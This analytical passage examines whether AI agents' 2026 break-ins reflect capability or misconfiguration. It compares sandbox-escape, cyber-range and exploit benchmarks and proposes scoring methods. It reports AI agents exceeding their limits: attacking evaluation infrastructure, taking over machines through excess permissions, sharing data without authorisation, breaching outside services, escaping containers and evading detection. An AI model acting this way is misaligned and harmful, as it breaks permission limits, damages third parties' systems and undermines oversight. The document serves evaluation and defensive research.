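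A forbidden web search and an attack on AISI's own systems also each count as one run with cheating. In an AISI exercise that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A weaker model with the same inclination might only have searched for the answer.

All eight models in the 100-scenario test frequently investigated a third party, which is the first stage of the attack, but they differed in whether they went on to build and deliver an attack. Capability may have little effect on how often an agent starts to misbehave but a large effect on how far it gets, which could reconcile the flat trend with the rising one among OpenAI's models. Evaluators who report a single rate will miss this difference. They could instead report, for each model, what share of the agents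 that reached one stage went on to the next.

### Changing the training while capability stays about the same

The cleanest way to tell whether capability or bad setup causes misbehavior is to train copies of the same model differently, which Anthropic has done twice.

In the simulated attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models in the first table attacked in any version of the scenario. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking. That variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval from about 26% to 52%, which implies around 50 runs. If each ordinary model had as many runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 7%, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The training probably made the model more willing to attack rather than more skilled, because the exploits were simple and the unmodified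 Opus 4.8 presumably could have managed them.

For the other comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. A typical environment sets an ordinary task that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic then compared this version with the finished Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and a language model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10.

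| Version | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Common starting point, midway through training | 5.2 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Both branches improved, but the one with more alignment training improved about twice as much. The test measured how the model reasons, not how often it attacks anyone, so it doesn't show that the extra training would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic thinks the extra training would likely have made the model less prone to the behaviour behind the worst incident.

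Mythos 5 lacked this training partly because of a product decision. Anthropic had trained two versions and left its early alignment environments out of the second because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. Mythos 5 leads most of the tables on this subject, and anyone who treats it just as the strongest model of its time will wrongly attribute the effects of that decision to capability.

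OpenAI's evidence is that out-of-bounds probing rose over a training run that contributed to its internal research model. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to do so. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had excessive permissions, used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for this. In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

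A model also becomes more capable during such a run, so a rise in probing fits both explanations. In Anthropic's records, however, Opus 5's mean score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 near the end, while the model was presumably also becoming more capable. The two companies measured different behaviours, so this is not a controlled comparison. But if greater capability were enough to make a model behave worse, Opus 5's score should not have fallen so much.

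### Do incentives matter more to stronger models?

These comparisons don't address an older worry about capability, which is that sufficiently capable agents will tend to protect themselves and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. On this view, stronger models' misbehaviour should depend more on what they stand to gain from it, even if they don't misbehave more often.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 samples. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should affect an agent with goals of its own: whether the agent has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with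 what the humans want, whether somebody plans to replace the agent, whether humans will review its actions, whether the misbehaviour would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

They fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

*chance of misbehaviour = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))*

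Here *b* is a baseline for a given model in a given environment, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Adding *c* to the sum multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by exp(*c*). This treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about equal to a rise from 33% to 50%, because the odds roughly double in both cases. It suits behaviour that is rare in some models and common in others.

To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much better the regression fits the data with the strategic features alone (*S*), with the others alone (*N*) and with all twelve (*T*). The strategic share is then:

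*(S − N + T) / 2T*

If the three improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share would be 55%. The strategic features add 60 when they come first and 50 when they come second, and the formula averages the two. This splits the overlap evenly, as Kitagawa did with death rates.

The actual share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most models. The researchers then sorted the models into four groups by capability, mainly using METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete, and found no clear trend in the strategic share from the weakest group to the strongest. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect. This is some evidence against the idea that models were calculating the consequences, although the researchers note that they conveyed this feature more subtly than the threats and conflicts.

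Stronger models did seem more sensitive to one strategic feature, goal conflict, according to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the research. It reports that goal conflict and goal instructions each changed the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Much of the stronger models' sensitivity to conflict came from the Claude 4.5 models, and the effect was especially large in one environment, where a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of AI chips. When their goals conflicted with the user's, these models often asked for clarification before sending the email. This counted as misbehaviour in the study because the decision was urgent, but a careful employee might do the same.

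The study can't show whether stronger models misbehave more overall, because the baseline *b* absorbs each model's general level of misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their environments before they saw any misbehaviour, so those levels would also mean little. The strongest group stops at Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out before any of the models in the tables above, so a trend that began with the 2026 models would not appear in the results.

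### Which pattern would implicate capability itself?

A rise in misbehaviour across successive releases doesn't show that capability is the cause, because each release also has new training. A better test would compare models that had the same mix of training environments and differed only in size or in the computing power used to train them. If the more skilled of these models misbehaved more often, it would be reasonable to suspect capability. Developers often train such families for other reasons and could run them through an exercise like the ones above. The evidence would be stronger if the same trend appeared at several companies, since their training mistakes are unlikely to be identical.

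The comparison would also need to account for models recognising that they are being tested. One way is to compare only runs in which neither the weaker nor the stronger model writes that it suspects a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

Even then, the slope could have two explanations. Stronger models might be more inclined to go out of bounds, or they might be equally inclined but meet fewer obstacles. Evaluators could test this by removing the obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code and mostly gave practical barriers as the reason, so they could rerun it with a working email account and a simple, ready-made exploit. If it then attacked about as often as GPT-6 Astra, the two models would be equally willing, and the rise from 0% to 32% would reflect skill. If it still held back, the later model's training would be the better place to look for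 the cause.

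## Do agents defeat well-defended systems or only find open ones?

Making a target easier can show whether a model is willing to attack it, while a harder target can show whether the model can get in when nobody has left anything open. That ability is closer to what people mean when they blame a break-in on capability.

The indicator is a pair of success rates for the same model, one against hardened targets and one against misconfigured targets. Hardened targets are systems that are patched, correctly configured and actively defended. Misconfigured targets are systems that a mistake in settings, permissions or passwords has left open. Testers measure both rates for each new generation of models, using the same targets each time.

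If agents break into only misconfigured targets, sloppy deployment explains the break-ins well, because correct settings would have kept the agents out. If their success rate on hardened targets rises toward their rate on misconfigured ones, correct settings are no longer enough to stop them, and capability is the better explanation. A rise on misconfigured targets alone is ambiguous, because a stronger model may find mistakes that weaker models and people overlook.

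### How a ceiling narrows the gap

In an invented example, a model improves steadily over four generations. Each new generation has about seven times the previous one's odds of breaking into any given target, and the odds are always 55 times as high for misconfigured targets as for hardened ones.

| Generation | Misconfigured targets | Hardened targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
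| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 points |

The gap between the misconfigured and hardened rates widens and then shrinks sharply, even though the models improve at a constant pace and hardening always has the same effect on their odds of success. The misconfigured rate cannot exceed 100%, so once it gets close, nearly all further improvement appears in the hardened rate. Someone who compared only the first two generations might think that defences were improving faster than the models, and someone who compared only the last two might think that the models had suddenly learned to defeat them.

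A model that breaks into 88% of hardened targets is still very capable, but the evidence for that is its success rate on hardened targets, not the gap between that rate and its rate on misconfigured ones. When the misconfigured rate reaches 100%, the gap is 100 minus the hardened rate, so it adds no information. The misconfigured rate is still useful as a control. If a model fails on both kinds of target, it may be weak in general or may not be trying, so its low score on hardened targets is little evidence of how strong the defences are.

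### Escaping from containers

Many developers run agents in containers, lightweight sandboxes that share the core of the host computer's operating system. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent must escape a container and read a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox.

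The researchers deliberately put a publicly known weakness in each task. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them, and two other experts checked the ratings. At level 1, the weakness is an obvious misconfiguration that takes less than ten minutes to exploit. At level 5, it is a complicated software flaw that takes one to two hours.

Each model made five attempts per task. The best models in the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did well at levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and never succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every task. It failed in 14 runs, all of which involved a sandbox crash, typically caused by the model's own exploit. If it made the full 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them.

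Some of this improvement came from a larger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, 40 times the 2.5 million allowed for the older ones, and Marchand and colleagues had already found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. The operator sets the budget, so the newer results reflect a change in configuration as well as a change in model.

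Unwillingness can also look like a lack of skill. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and the later GPT-5.2 in only 27%. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. But some of the apparent decline in skill may be unwillingness, since GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset and gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, while Opus 4.5 never gave up early.

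The larger problem for this indicator is that none of the 18 targets is hardened. Nobody monitors the agent, and available patches would have closed even the level 5 weaknesses. A rising score shows that models can exploit increasingly difficult weaknesses, but not that they can break into a hardened system.

Mythos Preview allows a rough comparison between flawed and well-defended systems. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the document Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, reports that outside testers also gave the model a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and it found no new way to exploit the sandbox. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, the model could escape all 18 flawed containers but not the sound sandbox, which fits the sloppy deployment explanation very well,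 at least for the spring of 2026.

### Networks with some defences

A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent must chain many steps, moving from machine to machine, to reach a goal such as stealing particular data. AISI has built several, with defences of different strengths.

| Range | Defences | Route to the goal | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Planted by AISI | Opus 5 finished in 8 of 10 attempts |
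| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, outdated protocols switched off, signed network traffic | Planted by AISI | No model had finished by July 2026; Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls than The Last Ones | None planted | GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 12 of 12 attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

The Last Ones and Doing Life are the closest thing to a matched pair of networks. Anthropic published AISI's results for both alongside Claude Opus 5 in July, and AISI describes the networks as similar apart from the basic defences in Doing Life. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones, which is weakly defended, most of the time but never finished Doing Life. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview showed the same pattern. By success rate alone, modest hardening stopped every model, although both Mythos models got as far as step 21 of Doing Life.

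The number of steps completed is less reassuring, because Opus 5 was one step from the end. Small improvements on single steps can also cause a sudden jump in how often an agent completes the whole attack. If an attack has 20 steps and an agent succeeds at each one 85% of the time, it completes the attack in about 4% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this arithmetic is only a guide, but it is another reason to report how far agents get as well as whether they finish.

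AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in the autumn both of those OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, using attack paths that AISI had not put there. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Because the range was the same, this is strong evidence of a difference between the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 76% to 100%.

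In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That seems sensible, but the result has two weaknesses as evidence about hardened targets. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, calls Zero Energy hardened, which is fair if the word refers only to settings and controls, but too generous if it also requires somebody to defend the system.

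The type of system also affects whether agents succeed. In AISI's Cooling Tower range, which simulates an industrial control system, only Mythos Preview had succeeded by July, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI describes the range as undefended, so the failures are not evidence that defences work. The models may have failed because industrial equipment is less familiar to them.

### When somebody fights back

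In the ranges AISI used up to July, alarms were recorded but nobody acted on them. AISI also lists other differences from a well-defended network, including that the ranges had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. An agent could therefore set off any number of alarms without being stopped. AISI could use the recorded alarms, without building a new range, to report how many successful runs set off an alarm early enough for a competent team to have stopped them.

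CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark from the security firm Irregular, includes monitoring that responds to the agent and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 3.3% on average, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. These rates are far enough below 100% for the benchmark to be useful for tracking progress. But the challenges have no undefended versions for comparison, so failures due to the monitoring can't be separated from those due to the length and difficulty of the attacks.

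Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models come closer to separating the two. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The newer model got better at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection. This could explain why Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" while AISI saw the same model solve Zero Energy every time. Zero Energy had no penalty for being detected. This is only a guess, because Irregular's targets may also have had better patches or tighter permissions than AISI's network.

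*OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes OpenAI's results from expert-led tests, in which Astra used previously unknown flaws to get through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Those were single products, not staffed networks, and the experts may have given the model more guidance than AISI did.

Together, these tests suggest that between the summer and autumn of 2026 the best models stopped depending on mistakes planted for them. They do not yet suggest that the models can reliably beat a defender who is paying attention. The most useful next test would run the same model on the same network twice with the same budget, once with a security team that responds to alarms and once without.

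### Field evidence: Anthropic's sandboxes

Anthropic's July incidents involved weak passwords and pages that required no login, so they are clearly cases of misconfiguration. In August, the company reported on a review of its own sandbox tooling. It ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, covering hacking exercises and other tasks. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, but it found no case in which a model broke the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources that were off limits. None of the misconfigurations led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

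We would expect this pattern if sloppy deployment were the cause, and the evidence is useful because it comes from ordinary evaluations rather than tests of escaping. But it is weaker evidence about capability than it appears. An agent that has found an open route has no reason to attack a closed one, and most agents in most evaluations have no reason to leave the sandbox at all. We can't calculate a success rate from the absence of examples without knowing how many agents seriously tried to break the boundary. The monitors may also have missed some cases.

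All comparisons of real victims are skewed because agents on the open internet can choose their targets and will tend to end up in the weakest ones. The internal research model in Anthropic's July disclosure scanned roughly 9,000 systems. If only one in a thousand had a serious misconfiguration, that would still be about nine systems. We would therefore expect to see victims with poor security whether or not the agents could defeat good defences.

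Despite the clean result, Anthropic has not assumed that its sandboxes will hold. It moved its high-risk hacking evaluations to stronger isolation and is assigning unreleased models to try to escape from the underlying software. If Anthropic published the number of attempts and successes for each model, this exercise could supply the missing figure for how often agents defeat well-defended systems.

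### Field evidence: OpenAI's "hardened production environments"

OpenAI draws a much stronger conclusion from its own incident, saying it showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Its technical report describes what the agents used in enough detail to check that claim. The last column of the table below gives this report's judgement of each opening, not OpenAI's.

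| System | What let the agents in | Could a routine check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, June | A credential shared by many workloads, combined with an unknown flaw | The shared credential, yes; the flaw, no |
| The same service, July | Another unknown flaw | No |
| Hugging Face's dataset servers | Exposed user credentials, combined with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems | The credentials, yes; the flaws, probably not |
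| An outside application that agents used as a relay | It required no login | Yes |
| A machine in OpenAI's research environment, July 19 | A recently published flaw | Yes, if patches were available and operators applied them promptly |

Describing the systems as "hardened" is partly right, but "partly defended" would be more accurate. No routine check would have revealed the unknown flaws, and the agents needed considerable skill to use them. However, the shared credential was a design choice, the relay was open to anybody, and a recently published flaw can be fixed by patching.

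It is harder to say how much the exposed Hugging Face credentials mattered. They belonged to users, and anyone can register an account there, so the agents could in principle have got similar access without them. But opening an account can be a serious obstacle for an agent, as it was for Mythos 5 at the Python package registry. The credentials probably saved the agents time and effort, while the flaws in Hugging Face's systems did more to turn a user's access into control of production machines.

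OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous models also uses the word "hardened". A model can reach the policy's Critical level by carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal, according to OpenAI's account of preparing Astra for release. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, High. In June, Irregular had similarly found clear limitations against hardened targets, according to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*.

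These ratings may still be right, because the internal research model carried out most of the July attack, and the policy rates single models while the attack involved hundreds of agents sharing what they found. But if Hugging Face was hardened in the policy's sense, a group of agents did something very close to what defines the Critical level. If it wasn't, the incident report uses "hardened" more loosely than the policy does. Either way, people need to agree on a definition of "hardened" before an attack happens.

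### Is every breached system misconfigured in hindsight?

A sceptic can object that the distinction between well-defended and open systems is circular. After a break-in, an investigator can nearly always find something that should have been different, such as a permission that was too broad or a service that should not have been running. If every successful attack counts as proof of misconfiguration, then agents never defeat well-defended systems, however skilled they are. Conversely, a company whose systems were breached may overstate how well it had defended them, because that makes it look better.

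Testers can prevent anyone from reclassifying a system after seeing the result by fixing the standard beforehand. They would write down what a hardened target must have, and someone independent would confirm that the system meets the list before the agents start. If an agent gets in, the system still counts as hardened. The list can be imperfect and still serve this purpose.

Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC advice that ordinary container separation is generally not a strong enough security boundary on its own, and that operators should use at least a virtual machine. By that standard, an agent that escapes from an ordinary container has not defeated a well-defended system, even if the container was fully patched and had no obvious mistakes.

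A misconfiguration in AISI's own platform shows why the order matters. When AISI had several models search the platform for weaknesses, the models found a route in that took five steps. AISI's engineers could follow it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In hindsight this is clearly a misconfiguration. Under a standard that requires only a routine review, however, the platform would have passed, and an agent that used this route would count as having defeated a hardened system. Counting it that way is more useful, because finding such a route takes skill that an ordinary reviewer may lack, and an operator who met the standard would still have had a break-in.

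Other mistakes deserve the blame they get in hindsight. While building SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on well-known default credentials in the virtual machine. Any reasonable setup standard would forbid such credentials. Specialists designing a test of escapes still left them in, which suggests that a written standard is not enough unless somebody also checks the finished environment. The same goes for the setup error in Zero Energy. Runs with a head start should not count as full successes against a hardened network unless the models also succeed without it.

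A fixed standard of defence will become outdated as patches and normal practice improve. When testers update a range, they could run the same generation of models against both the old and new versions, so that nobody mistakes a change in the defences for a change in the models. Statisticians do something similar with price indices when shoppers start to buy different goods, measuring the old and new baskets together for a while.

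Operators should strengthen their defenses now rather than wait for the standard to catch up. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to have the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses before the real exercise begins, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out under close supervision. This is good protection but a poor measure of skill, because each stronger model would face a sandbox that it had already helped to repair. Success rates could stay flat for years while the models became more skilled. To measure skill, testers also need an unchanging target that no model has helped to fix.

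## Are the weaknesses that agents exploit new?

Testers can compare hardened and misconfigured targets only in exercises they control. After a real break-in, investigators have no matched pair to compare, but they usually know which weaknesses the agent used, and these are evidence about the cause. An exposed password suggests that whoever exposed it was at fault, but nobody can reasonably blame an operator for not patching a flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about.

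If agents keep getting in through old, avoidable weaknesses, poor configuration explains the break-ins well, no matter how many there are. Greater capability is the better explanation if agents increasingly need new weaknesses to get in.

### Five levels of novelty

An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw. The scale below runs from weaknesses that need no exploit to ones that nobody has described.

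| Level | What the agent has to do | What the operator could have done | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open path or exposed password | Notice it and use it | Close the path or change the password | Most of Anthropic's break-ins |
| 2. Known flaw with a public exploit | Recognise the flawed software, then fetch and adapt the exploit | Install the patch quickly | A machine in OpenAI's research environment, July 19 |
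| 3. Known flaw, no public exploit | Turn a description of the flaw into a working attack | Install the patch, with more time to do it | No clear case |
| 4. Zero-day | Find the flaw as well as exploit it | Limit the damage, since no patch exists | OpenAI's package service, June |
| 5. Several flaws combined into a new route | Plan a sequence in which each step makes the next possible | Add independent layers of defence | Hugging Face, July |

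At each higher level, the agent gets less help from other people and the operator's mistakes matter less. At level 2 somebody else has written the attack, at level 3 somebody has only described the flaw, and at level 4 the agent has neither an attack nor a description to work from. An exposed password endangers one organisation, and an old flaw endangers organisations that are slow to update, but a zero-day endangers everyone who runs the software, including careful operators.

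The order holds only on average. According to gentic.news, Claude Mythos Preview reproduced a publicly known browser flaw that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year, which was probably harder than finding many zero-days. Some unknown flaws are easy to find. Anthropic's internal research model got into one company's web application partly through a very common type of flaw. If nobody had reported that flaw, it was a zero-day, even though ordinary scanning tools look for flaws of that type. It makes sense to reserve level 4 for flaws in widely used software that other people have had good reason to examine.

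Level 5 needs a similar restriction. Otherwise, an open connection plus a default password would get the top score. A combination should count as level 5 only if at least two of its necessary steps are at level 3 or above.

Some attacks don't fit on the scale. The fake identities in AISI's July incident targeted a volunteer's trust rather than a software flaw. An attack can therefore be dangerous without using any new weakness.

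### The hardest necessary step

OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials, a known flaw and several zero-days within one campaign. Someone who scores the campaign by its easiest step will call it misconfiguration, and someone who picks the most impressive step will call it capability. It is better to score each break-in by the hardest step the agent could not have done without. Since an agent may have several ways in, the rule is:

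*score = the lowest value, across all available routes, of the hardest step on each route*

Suppose an agent could reach a database by combining an exposed password (level 1) with a zero-day (level 4), or by using a known flaw for which it had to write the exploit (level 3). The hardest step is level 4 on the first route and level 3 on the second. The break-in scores 3 even if the agent took the first route, because it could have got in without the zero-day. Investigators should still record the level 4 step as evidence of the agent's skill.

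The rule gives very different scores to different events in OpenAI's campaign. The Hugging Face break-in scores 5 because the agents needed an unknown flaw to reach the internet and further flaws to take control of Hugging Face's machines. The June takeover of the package service scores 4. OpenAI reports that on July 19 agents fetched a published exploit for a known flaw and customised it to take over a machine in the research environment. That takeover scores 2, and it doesn't affect the Hugging Face score because it played no part in that attack.

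Reusing earlier agents' key material on the same day scores only 1 by itself. But the key was there because of much harder break-ins, so investigators should also score the connected sequence.

The score shows how much skill the break-in required, but the operator can still be at fault when the score is high. In June the agents also needed the credential that OpenAI had shared among many workloads. Mistakes that the break-in depended on should be reported alongside the score.

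SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a less dramatic view of the OpenAI case: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." This fairly describes the kinds of attack, which any security professional would recognise. But a familiar kind of flaw can still be new in a particular product, and no operator can patch it until the product's maker learns of it. The article also advises treating OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborates it. JFrog, which makes the package software, has since corroborated the flaws in its own product. Its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls them genuine zero-days and describes releasing fixes. A software maker has little commercial reason to invent serious flaws in its own product.

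### What three benchmarks measure

Level 3 barely appears in the published incidents, but benchmarks measure it better than any other level. CyberGym covers an earlier stage, with 1,507 tasks in which a model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw. Triggering a flaw may do no more than crash a program.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent the flawed code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn these into an attack that lets it run commands it has no permission to run. The 898 tasks use real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

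To pass, the agent must retrieve a hidden flag, and a second AI agent, acting as judge, must confirm from the transcript that the first agent used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two such judges against experts' labels for 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

*ExploitBench* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, gives credit for partial progress. It tests models on 41 patched flaws in the same JavaScript engine, with the standard protections left on, according to the research group Epoch AI. It measures 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to full control. Partial credit is more useful for early warning than a pass-or-fail score, because models may climb several tiers before any completes an attack. Anthropic found that every model it compared could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 got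 any further.

Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than triggering it. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, which tests triggering. ExploitGym tests exploitation, and its flaws in ordinary programs come mostly from CyberGym's collection, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 71 of those 520 tasks, or 14%. That figure probably understates its skill, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and the agents had only two hours per task. Even so, a high CyberGym score clearly doesn't mean that a model can break into systems. Epoch AI notes that scores on several older tests were too close to the maximum to show how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

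Finding flaws is a separate skill from exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at finding flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. An agent needs both skills at level 4, whereas at level 3 someone else has already found the flaw.

The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, The Decoder, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column shows results from OpenAI's own test on 20 more recent flaws.

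| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | 20 recent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 17.5% | Top tier on 21 of 41 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 13.4% | Top tier on 2 of 41 | – |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 39.5% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30.3% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 22.0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – | – |
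| GPT-6 Astra | – | 42.4% | 100% | 39.0% |

Models are getting better at exploiting flaws. In May, GPT-5.5 reached the top tier of ExploitBench on two flaws, and by the autumn Astra had a perfect score. SANS Internet Storm Center's figure of roughly 10–20% for the strongest models was about right for ExploitGym in May but is now out of date. It was never right for CyberGym.

Small differences between ExploitGym scores are less reliable. Only the first two scores in that column come from Wang and colleagues' own runs, and the other runs may have used different time limits or scoring methods. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never implemented a check on how its agents obtained their flags. If OpenAI's published scores also lack that check, they are closer to counts of all captured flags, which can be much higher than counts of flags captured using the assigned flaw. In Wang and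 colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120.

The other 90 flags, and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226, are some evidence of level 4 skill. In most of the cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. In a few, it decided that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched for an entirely different one. However, the software was old, and the agents may already have known about some of its other flaws. OpenAI's evidence is stronger because Astra found and used two zero-days during the test on recent flaws. OpenAI is reporting both to the software's maintainers.

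### Skill in a test and use without being asked

Every one of these benchmarks instructs the agent to attack, so the scores measure capability and not propensity.

A model's capability and its propensity to misbehave can diverge widely. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* recounts OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, although Astra is much better at writing exploits. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, Astra instead attacked more often than Sol, but the tests counted different things and Astra often thought AISI's setting was fake. Neither result can be inferred from the exploit benchmarks, so forecasting incidents from those scores also requires a separate measure of propensity.

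Unwillingness can also distort benchmark scores. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. Opus 4.7 had seven successes, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, but this may only be because the newer model gave up sooner.

### Flaws that a model may have seen before

Writing an exploit for a known flaw is much easier if the agent has seen a working exploit in its training data or can find one online. The attack then looks like level 3 but is closer to level 2. ExploitBench could have this problem because all the flaws it tests are public.

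OpenAI was worried that models might already know older flaws, so it built its test on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's success rate fell from 100% on the older flaws to 39.0% on the recent ones, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Familiarity with the older flaws may explain much of the drop, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. The comparison between the models is more informative than the drop. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol on the recent flaws and used far fewer tokens, so better recall of old exploits is unlikely to account for its whole lead.

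Training data can't explain everything on the older tests either. According to gentic.news, Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, read Mythos Preview's transcripts and found an exploit technique that he and a colleague had dismissed as too complex. A model can't easily copy an attack that experts decided not to attempt, though someone else might have published something similar.

For real incidents, investigators can search the agent's transcript for downloads of public exploits and check whether the flaw became public before the model's training cutoff. If either is true, they should treat the score as an upper limit.

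### Flaws that need an unsafe setting

A new flaw can be harmless unless the operator has chosen a bad setting. At first sight, this seems true of the flaws in Artifactory, the software behind OpenAI's package service. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the July 27 update fixed several flaws that together could allow a critical attack if Anonymous Access is enabled. That setting, which lets people use the service without logging in, is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production.

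JFrog's advisories for the individual flaws don't support moving OpenAI's incident down to level 1, though someone who read only that notice might do so. According to JFrog, the flaw that matches OpenAI's description of the June takeover needed only an ordinary user's credentials, and OpenAI had given its agents such credentials. The flaw that a research agent used to tamper with stored software images in July also needs a logged-in user. Neither flaw required anonymous access, but OpenAI says that the key material agents recovered on July 19 was in a part of the service that anyone could read without logging in.

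On August 28, JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in the same product. Under the default configuration, it could give an attacker administrator rights without a login. JFrog's entry doesn't connect the flaw with OpenAI's agents, but the flaw shows why investigators have to check which settings each vulnerability requires and not rely on a single notice about the product.

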